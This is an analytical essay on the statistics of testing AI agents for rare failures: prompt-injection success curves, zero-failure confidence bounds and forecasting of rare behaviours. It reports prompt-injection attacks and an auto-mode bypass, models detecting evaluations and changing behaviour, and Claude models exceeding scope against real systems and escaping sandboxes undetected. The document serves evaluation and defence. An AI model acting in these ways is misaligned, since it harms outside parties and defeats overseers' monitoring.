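This is a case of Jensen's inequality, because a scenario's chance of at least one failure rises more slowly as its failure rate increases. "At least once" counts only the first failure in a scenario. With ten runs, raising a scenario's failure rate from zero to 10% raises its chance of at least one failure from zero to 65%. Raising the rate from 50% to 60% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the scenario was already almost certain to fail at least once. When failures are concentrated in a few scenarios, most of those failures are repeats that don't raise the score.

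For two runs, the size of the error is exact:

average of [1 − (1 − p)^2] = 1 − (1 − μ)^2 − τ^2

where τ^2 (tau squared) is the variance of the failure rates between scenarios. For the uneven agent, the formula applied to the average gives 1.99%, τ^2 is 0.49%, and the true chance of a failure in two runs is 1.50%. For larger k, the error depends on the whole distribution of rates and not only on its variance.

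Real agents are much closer to the uneven case. The table compares the five-run scores that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for two coding agents with the scores each agent's average would imply if all tasks were equally hard.

| Agent's model | Average success | At least one success in five | If tasks were equal | Five successes in five | If tasks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
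| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

When Devstral-2 ran the same task five times, it had a mix of successes and failures only 27% of the time. If every task had the same chance of success, this would have happened 89% of the time. Most of the apparent randomness in a single pass through this benchmark therefore comes from differences between tasks rather than chance variation between runs of the same task.

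Attacks on safety training show the same pattern. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attempts to get several models to comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts followed 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. The average across prompts rose far more slowly, because the models complied with the easy prompts in the first few attempts and only the hard ones were left.

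If an attack has a 50% chance of success on every prompt, only 0.1% of prompts remain unbroken after ten attempts. If the success rates are instead spread evenly between zero and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the share unbroken after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of prompts with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, the unbroken share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). This is much slower than the exponential decline in any one prompt's chance of remaining unbroken. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but it fits this explanation. The attacker broke it on every prompt within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of nearly immune prompts to slow the decline.

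### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of how often prompt injections succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) lists the figures for all five models. The columns marked "formula" show the success rates that the one-attempt rate would imply if every scenario were equally vulnerable and every attempt independent.

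| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Formula | Within 100 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100. A simple mixture reproduces all three of the model's figures. If 63% of scenarios were vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the other 37% were immune, the attacker would succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100.

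That match is weak evidence that 37% of the scenarios are immune. The mixture has two adjustable numbers and only three results to fit, and a success rate of one in 10,000 would look the same as immunity at 100 attempts. A smooth spread of rates fits less well. A beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities, gives a success rate of about 28% within ten attempts when adjusted to match the other two results. But the benchmark behind the chart has only 44 scenarios, so the six-point difference could be chance.

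#### What could cause the gap

The benchmark came from a public competition in spring 2025, described by Zou and colleagues (2025) in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, an average of 107 per scenario. For the Opus 4.5 chart, Gray Swan used attacks from this pool that had worked on several models. (Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases.)

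The most likely cause is that some scenarios are harder to break than others. A separate test in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5 supports this. In that test, an automated attacker refined its attacks over 200 attempts against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios. Single attempts succeeded 14.2% of the time with extended thinking and 28.4% without it, but the attacker broke 12 of the 14 scenarios within 200 attempts in both cases. It is hard to explain why doubling the success rate did not increase the number of broken scenarios unless the last two were much harder than the rest.

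Without extended thinking, Opus 4.5 had a one-attempt rate of 0.71% on these scenarios, and the attacker broke four of them. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about 11. The shortfall is more striking because the attacker learned as it went, which should have made later attempts more effective than the formula assumes. In the newer computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, the attacker broke one scenario, but would have broken about nine if its successes had been spread evenly.

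Attempts that resemble each other could also flatten the curve. Zou and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked across at least five scenarios and two models. One template, with a slot for the harmful request, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios they tried on Gemini 1.5 Flash. If an attacker sends 100 variations on one template and the first fails, the other 99 will probably fail too, so the 100 variations are closer to one independent attempt than to 100.

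Similarity between attempts doesn't flatten the curve if the tester draws each attempt independently from the whole pool. Even if the pool contains near-copies, every draw has the same chance of success in a given scenario, so the formula holds for that scenario. Similarity is therefore a plausible explanation for a flatter curve when an attacker relies on one favourite method, but a weaker one when a benchmark samples widely.

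The reason some scenarios remain unbroken matters to a defender. If a feature protects them, such as the agent having no tool that can send data out, the developer can copy that feature elsewhere. But if the attacker just ran out of ideas, a new one may break them all.

### More runs or more scenarios

The same variation between scenarios determines how an evaluator should spend a limited number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu treat an evaluation as two rounds of chance. The evaluator first draws M scenarios from all those the agent might meet, each with its own failure rate p. The agent then runs each scenario N times, and each run fails with that scenario's probability. (Their own word for a fixed task is "instance".)

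The measured rate in one scenario differs from the overall average for two reasons. The scenario may be easier or harder than most, which contributes the variance τ^2. The runs may also be lucky or unlucky, which contributes p(1 − p)/N. Writing s^2 for the average of p(1 − p), and averaging over M independent scenarios, gives

variance of the measured average = τ^2/M + s^2/(M × N)

N appears only in the second term, so more runs reduce the chance variation within each tested scenario but don't change τ^2/M, because they provide no information about untested scenarios. More scenarios shrink both terms. In Milletarì and Kundu's 20-task simulation, even unlimited runs would have cut the standard error only from 7.3 points to about 7.1.

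The two agents from the start of this section illustrate how this affects test design. For both, τ^2 and s^2 add up to 0.0099. The even agent's variance is all s^2, while the uneven agent has 0.0049 in τ^2 and 0.0050 in s^2. The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 runs, with scenarios drawn at random from a large population.

| Design | Standard error, even agent | Standard error, uneven agent | Chance that the uneven agent never fails |
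|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | Under 0.01% |
| 50 scenarios, 20 runs each | 0.3 points | 1.0 point | 36% |
| 10 scenarios, 100 runs each | 0.3 points | 2.2 points | 82% |

With 10 scenarios, the uneven agent will probably get through 1,000 runs without a failure, although its true failure rate is 1%. With 1,000 scenarios, it will almost certainly fail at least once. The even agent will almost certainly fail at least once with either design.

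Evaluators still have reasons to repeat scenarios. One run per scenario can't tell the two agents apart, since both fail in about 10 scenarios out of 1,000. Two runs can start to separate them, because the even agent would fail both runs in one scenario out of 10,000 and the uneven agent in one out of 200. Repeats also help a developer find out which scenarios need fixing. If the aim is only to compare two versions of an agent on a fixed set of scenarios, variation in the wider population doesn't matter, and more runs can make the comparison as precise as anyone wants.

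Cost matters too, because writing a realistic scenario usually takes much longer than running it again. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

N = √[(cost of a new scenario / cost of a run) × (s^2/τ^2)]

If creating a new scenario takes as many resources as 100 runs, about 10 runs per scenario is best for the uneven agent. The more the scenarios differ, the fewer runs each one should get. Evaluators don't know τ^2 in advance, but they could estimate it roughly from a small pilot with a few runs per scenario.

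All this assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from the situations the agent will face, which is seldom true in safety testing. People write the scenarios deliberately, often as variations on a few ideas, and 200 versions of one phishing email are not 200 independent scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks. They also show that the same calculation applies to the kinds of work the tasks come from. For example, the further training that helped their model so much in banking support raised its average success in retail by only 3.9 points. Their benchmark has about 500 tasks, but these come from only five lines of business, so the sample size for predicting performance in a new one is five.

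### When copies of an agent fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same model, instructions and tools. If a web page or an odd request triggers a failure in one copy, it is likely to trigger the same failure in others. Chance still affects each run independently, but every copy has the same failure rate in that scenario, and that rate may be very high.

When failures are concentrated, one failure in a scenario is evidence that other copies of the agent will fail there too. After an agent fails in a randomly chosen scenario, the chance that another copy fails in the same one is the average of p^2 divided by μ. This is still 1% for the even agent, but 50% for the uneven agent.

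If 10,000 copies of either agent all meet the same randomly chosen scenario, the expected number of failures is 100. The even agent will produce roughly that many, while the uneven agent has a 98% chance of producing none and a 2% chance of producing about 5,000. Staff who could correct 100 mistaken payments in an afternoon may not be able to correct 5,000 in that time.

Shared failures also weaken the common precaution of having one copy check another. Suppose a mistake gets through only when both copies fail. If each copy fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. With the uneven agent, both fail 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. The check still halves the number of mistakes, but the company probably expected a much larger reduction.

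A recent incident shows failures concentrated in one setup. In a hacking exercise, AISI had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organizations. That rate is far too high to be a freak event in that setup. It can't be used to estimate how often the model does such things elsewhere, because people examined this exercise closely as a result of something going wrong in it.

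Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

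Dividing four by 481 million gives a rate of about one in 120 million, which is nearly meaningless because the search was intentionally broad and most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. A more useful rate would count only runs in which the model had been told it was in a simulation but was really online. Someone planning another hacking test needs that rate, though neither rate is relevant to using Claude to edit documents.

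Buying agents from different developers spreads the risk, though not completely. Zou and colleagues found that attacks developed against one model often worked on others, especially models from the same developer, and that attacks that worked on more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. A company that has one developer's agent check another's should therefore measure how often both fail in the same scenario, because multiplying their separate failure rates will probably underestimate the rate of joint failure.

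## What a test with no failures shows

An agent that completes 100 runs without a failure may be incapable of failing, or it may fail 1% of the time and have been lucky. A test with no failures rules out only failure rates high enough that at least one failure would very probably have appeared.

### The bound from clean runs

To find the highest failure rate q that is still plausible after n clean, independent runs, set the chance of such a result to 5% and solve for q:

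(1 − q)^n = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher rate, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. This value of q is the 95% upper bound.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer, q ≈ 3/n. Taking logarithms turns the first equation into n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3, so nq is about 3.

| Clean runs | Exact bound | Rule of three |
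|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, or 460,000 for 99% confidence. If one run fails, the evaluator needs about 474,000 runs in total to support the same rate at 95%. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the agent has changed, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

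The agent also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in a million, the chance is 74%. The grader has to be reliable too. If it misses half of all failures, n clean runs support an upper bound of only about 6/n on the failure rate.

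### Exact intervals and prior beliefs

The usual margin of error doesn't work for a test with no failures. It is calculated from the observed failure rate, so when that rate is zero, the margin is zero too and the agent appears to be perfect. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. For c failures in n runs, its upper limit is the failure rate at which c or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its lower limit is the rate at which c or more would have a 2.5% chance. Two failures in 100 runs give an interval from 0.24% to 7.0%.

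With no failures, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This upper limit is higher than 3/n because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top. Statistical software may therefore report 0.51% for 720 clean runs where the rule of three gives 0.42%. The interval is called "exact" because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. "Exact" does not mean that the runs were independent or resembled real use.

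Neither method gives the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound. A Bayesian calculation does, but it requires a prior, which states how likely each failure rate was before the test. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the chance that the true rate exceeds x after n clean runs is (1 − x)^(n + 1). The 95% bound is then almost identical to the earlier one, and the chance that the next n runs will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or barely more than half.

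Other priors can lead to very different conclusions from the same 720 clean runs.

| Assumption before the test | Conclusion after 720 clean runs |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 95% chance that the rate is below 0.41% |
| The same, plus earlier evidence worth 10,000 clean runs | 95% chance that the rate is below 0.028% |
| 50% chance that the agent cannot fail, otherwise every rate is equally likely | 99.9% chance that the agent cannot fail |

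The first prior is too pessimistic for most products because it assumes a 50% chance that the agent fails in more than half of its runs. With the last prior, a modest test can show that the agent is nearly perfect, but only because the evaluator assumed that perfection was likely. A prior can legitimately include evidence from similar agents or earlier versions. To support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 after 720 clean runs, that evidence would have to be equivalent to about 299,000 more clean runs.

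### 720 attacks without a success

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks each of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test it commissioned from an outside tester, Trajectory Labs. The tester wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

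None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool with its own automatic reviewer, was 5.83%.

If every scenario is equally vulnerable, all 720 runs count as independent and the upper bound for each Claude model is 0.42%. If an attack either always works in a given scenario or never does, the nine repeats add no information, so only the 72 scenarios count and the bound is 4.1%. The data can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because estimating how much scenarios differ requires some successful attacks, and there were none.

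Suppose some share of scenarios like these is vulnerable and the rest are immune. The table shows the largest vulnerable share consistent with a test with no failures, at 95% confidence.

| Success rate per attempt where vulnerable | Largest share of scenarios vulnerable | Average success rate over all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63% |
| 1% | 43% | 0.43% |
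| 0.42% | 100% | 0.42% |

Ten repeats will find nearly every scenario where the attack works half the time, but they will miss most of those where it works 1% of the time. Someone worried about an attacker who searches for a weak spot should use the 4% bound, since the attack might work on the first attempt in up to one scenario in 25. Even that bound holds only if the 72 scenarios are independent. If they were variations on 12 ideas, the bound could be as high as 22%.

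#### How much auto mode contributed

The test is also weak evidence of how much auto mode helped. With no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, there would be about a one in seven chance of seeing no successes in that many attempts even if auto mode did nothing.

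Two other tests in Anthropic's report examined the classifier more directly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it let through 11% of the clearly dangerous commands. Both tests gave the classifier dangerous actions to judge, whereas Trajectory Labs' attacks had to fool the model first. The models therefore probably contributed more to the clean result than auto mode did.

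#### An attack from outside the test

Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the bound applies to attacks developed that way. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher then used an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios and reported success rates of 60% to 80% in samples of five runs.

The Clopper-Pearson interval for three successes in five runs is 15% to 95%, so even with so few runs, chance alone doesn't explain the gap between this result and a 4% bound. The two results are still compatible, as Crosley points out. The bound applies to the average success rate over scenarios drawn from the same source as the 72. It doesn't cover an attack that this source would never have produced, and more runs of the same 72 scenarios would not have changed that.

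A public challenge in early 2026 had the same limitation. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and all of them failed. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per email. Because one person's emails probably resembled each other, it is safer to count people instead, which gives a bound of 0.15%. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training against prompt injection is working, but added that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The challenge also tested only one assistant, with one set of instructions.

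### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested. The runs are then not a fair sample of its behaviour in real use, however carefully the evaluator chose the scenarios.

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The figure comes from research that AISI published in December 2026, which 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) summarizes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated in its written reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

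A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act any differently. Anthropic tried to measure how this awareness affected choices in its audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of being tested was connected to the model's actions. The judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

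A safety bound can change considerably if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs without a failure, but always behaves perfectly when it recognises a test. Then only the runs in which it didn't recognise the test provide evidence about its behaviour in real use.

| Runs affected by recognition | Runs that count | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
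| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 96% | 40 | 7.2% |

The last row is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave normally. The 43% and 96% figures come from different tests, so neither necessarily applies to a third.

#### What recognition does to behaviour

Models may behave better when they think someone is checking. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

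Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nobody real will get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. This belief can't fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other developers' models.

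They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises deserves less credit, because it shows that the model can behave well when it thinks someone is watching, and a developer usually wants to know what it does otherwise.

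Evaluators could measure the effect by running the same scenarios in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic data and tool responses. They would need about 1,100 independent runs of each version to reliably distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 4% one. If neither version produces any failures, the two could still have different, very low failure rates.

### The argument from life-critical software

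Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants had to show that failure rates were very low long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not show this. They noted that life-critical systems typically must have a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

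A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. The table shows how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long to support this rate at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli add that testers of expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

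They also considered projecting a program's future reliability from the improvement after each repair. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six repairs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and just finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. (Newer methods of forecasting rare AI failures make different assumptions.)

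Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about testing in 1993. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for validating its most critical class of software, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

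#### How far the argument applies to AI

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the aircraft standard drops to 16 days. Some AI products come closer to this exception than a flight computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each run takes an hour, 1,000 copies could complete 300,000 runs in under two weeks, which is enough to test for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Testing for a rate of 1 in a billion would still take more than 300 years.

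Writing enough different scenarios and checking the results may be harder than running the agent. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. They also assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and say that testing would be even harder if it changed over time. For an agent that reads hostile text, that chance will change whenever attackers find a better method.

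### Combining tests with other evidence

One reply is that when an agent has several layers of protection, evaluators can test each separately. If attacks get past the model 0.09% of the time and the classifier misses 11% of those, about 1 in 10,000 attacks will succeed. Confirming that rate by testing the whole system would take 30,000 runs with no successful attack, many more than Anthropic's published tests used.

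As when one agent checks another, multiplying the rates doesn't account for the possibility that the two layers fail together, especially if similar models power them. Butler and Finelli made this objection to safety systems built from several separately written programs. Experiments can't confirm that the programs fail independently at very low rates, because that would require enough testing to observe the rare joint failures.

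People are a more obviously different layer, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. But the paid testers caught just 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests for permission but 39% of the plans it presents, so human review probably works better when the agent asks rarely and about something important.

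Evidence from real use can also supplement a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident response. A gradual release provides runs that are, by definition, representative of at least the first users, but failures in those runs can have real consequences.

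### Limiting the harm by design

The other reply is to build the system so that its safety doesn't depend on a failure rate too low to measure. An agent with an enforced spending limit of $200 a day can't lose more than that by overspending, whether it fails once in a million runs or once in ten. An evaluator still has to check that the limit works, but that is much easier than predicting what a language model will do with every possible input.

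Johnson and Butler make a similar case for life-critical computers in *Design for Validation*. Engineers can check a system by mathematical proof only if they design it for that, for example by limiting the number of interacting parts. A large language model isn't designed that way, but the software that controls its access to files, money and the internet can be.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the researcher who got past auto mode also advises running coding agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and controlling what they can send over the network. Even after 6,000 failed attacks, Willison would not use an agent in any live system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. Anthropic has added a "hard deny" rule against sending private data outside, but the rule relies on the classifier recognising what the agent is doing. Removing the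 agent's network connection would block such transfers without relying on the classifier.

Isolation depends on the strength of the sandbox. AISI instructed models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps, which suggests that a stronger sandbox helps even if it is imperfect.

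Restrictions make an agent less useful, since an agent without email access can't answer email. They also help only when another system can block the harmful action. If a model explains how to make a biological weapon, the answer itself is the harm, and no spending limit or sandbox can contain it once a person has read it. A developer can put a filter between the model and the user, but the filter can also fail, and showing that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes another 300,000 runs without a failure.

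## Whether rare failures can be forecast from smaller tests

A developer that expects a billion requests can't run a billion tests, and 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Some researchers try to forecast rarer failures by measuring how close a model came to failing, because two queries that both passed may have had very different chances of failing. Others have proved that a fixed number of runs per scenario generally can't determine what would happen with more runs per scenario, however many scenarios the evaluator adds.

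These results conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different kinds of extrapolation. Using results from 1,000 queries to predict what will happen with a million new ones requires an assumption about queries nobody has tried, while predicting 1,000 runs of each query from ten requires an assumption about failure rates too low to show up in ten runs.

### Measuring near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that rare failures can be forecast from smaller tests. They start from a query's elicitation probability, their term for the chance that it produces a failure on a single run. A query that the model refused in the test might have an elicitation probability of 1% or one in a billion, and a forecaster can use that difference even if the test produced no failures.

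From these probabilities they define three measures of risk. The table works them out for two imaginary sets of 10,000 queries.

| Measure | Definition | Every query fails 0.1% of the time | One query always fails, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the queries | 0.1% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries above a threshold, here 50% | 0% | 0.01% |
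| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure with one run per query | 99.995% | 100% |

Aggregate risk is the at-least-once score computed with a different query for each run. As the first set shows, it can be close to 1 even when no single query is especially dangerous.

### Extending a line from the ten worst queries

All three measures depend heavily on the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how those probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps.

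1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher p gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000 queries, and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
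4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

If the line gives the worst of 100 queries a 0.01% chance of failure and the worst of 1,000 a 0.1% chance, then every tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by three quarters, where p is the worst query's chance of failure.

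| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the way a model's prediction error falls during training. The straight line is therefore a reasonable guess, but it could still bend beyond the tested range.

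### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each one. Most forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from its tail.

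The first three rows of the table show average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors, so 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Misuse forecasts | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Error in behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 19 | 330 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

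Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true risk. For worst-query forecasts more generally, the figure was 72%. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of a factor of 47, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,000 on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast should worry more about those misses than about the average error.

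The direction of the Gumbel-tail method's errors is more reassuring. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time. In these tests, the Gumbel-tail method does so less often, while the log-normal baseline tends to underestimate it.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific sentence, which software can calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating any text. But a model can reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key term anywhere in the response. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by 17 percentage points on average, and correctly predicted whether its probability of producing the term would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

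The researchers tested misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions, each offering one misaligned and one harmless option. The questions covered power-seeking, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own weights or other important information to an outside system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), which gave it jobs in fields such as sales or medicine. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

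The method's advantage was much smaller in the more useful cases, where no prompt in the small test made the misaligned answer more likely than not. Its error there was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. Its forecasts of how many prompts would make the model favour the misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the baseline. These figures pool all three kinds of action, so they don't show how well the method forecasts power-seeking alone. A model's choice between two written options also may not match what it does as an agent.

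### When the test lacks the worst kind of query

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on less uniform data. They took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60, although this was only an eightfold extrapolation.

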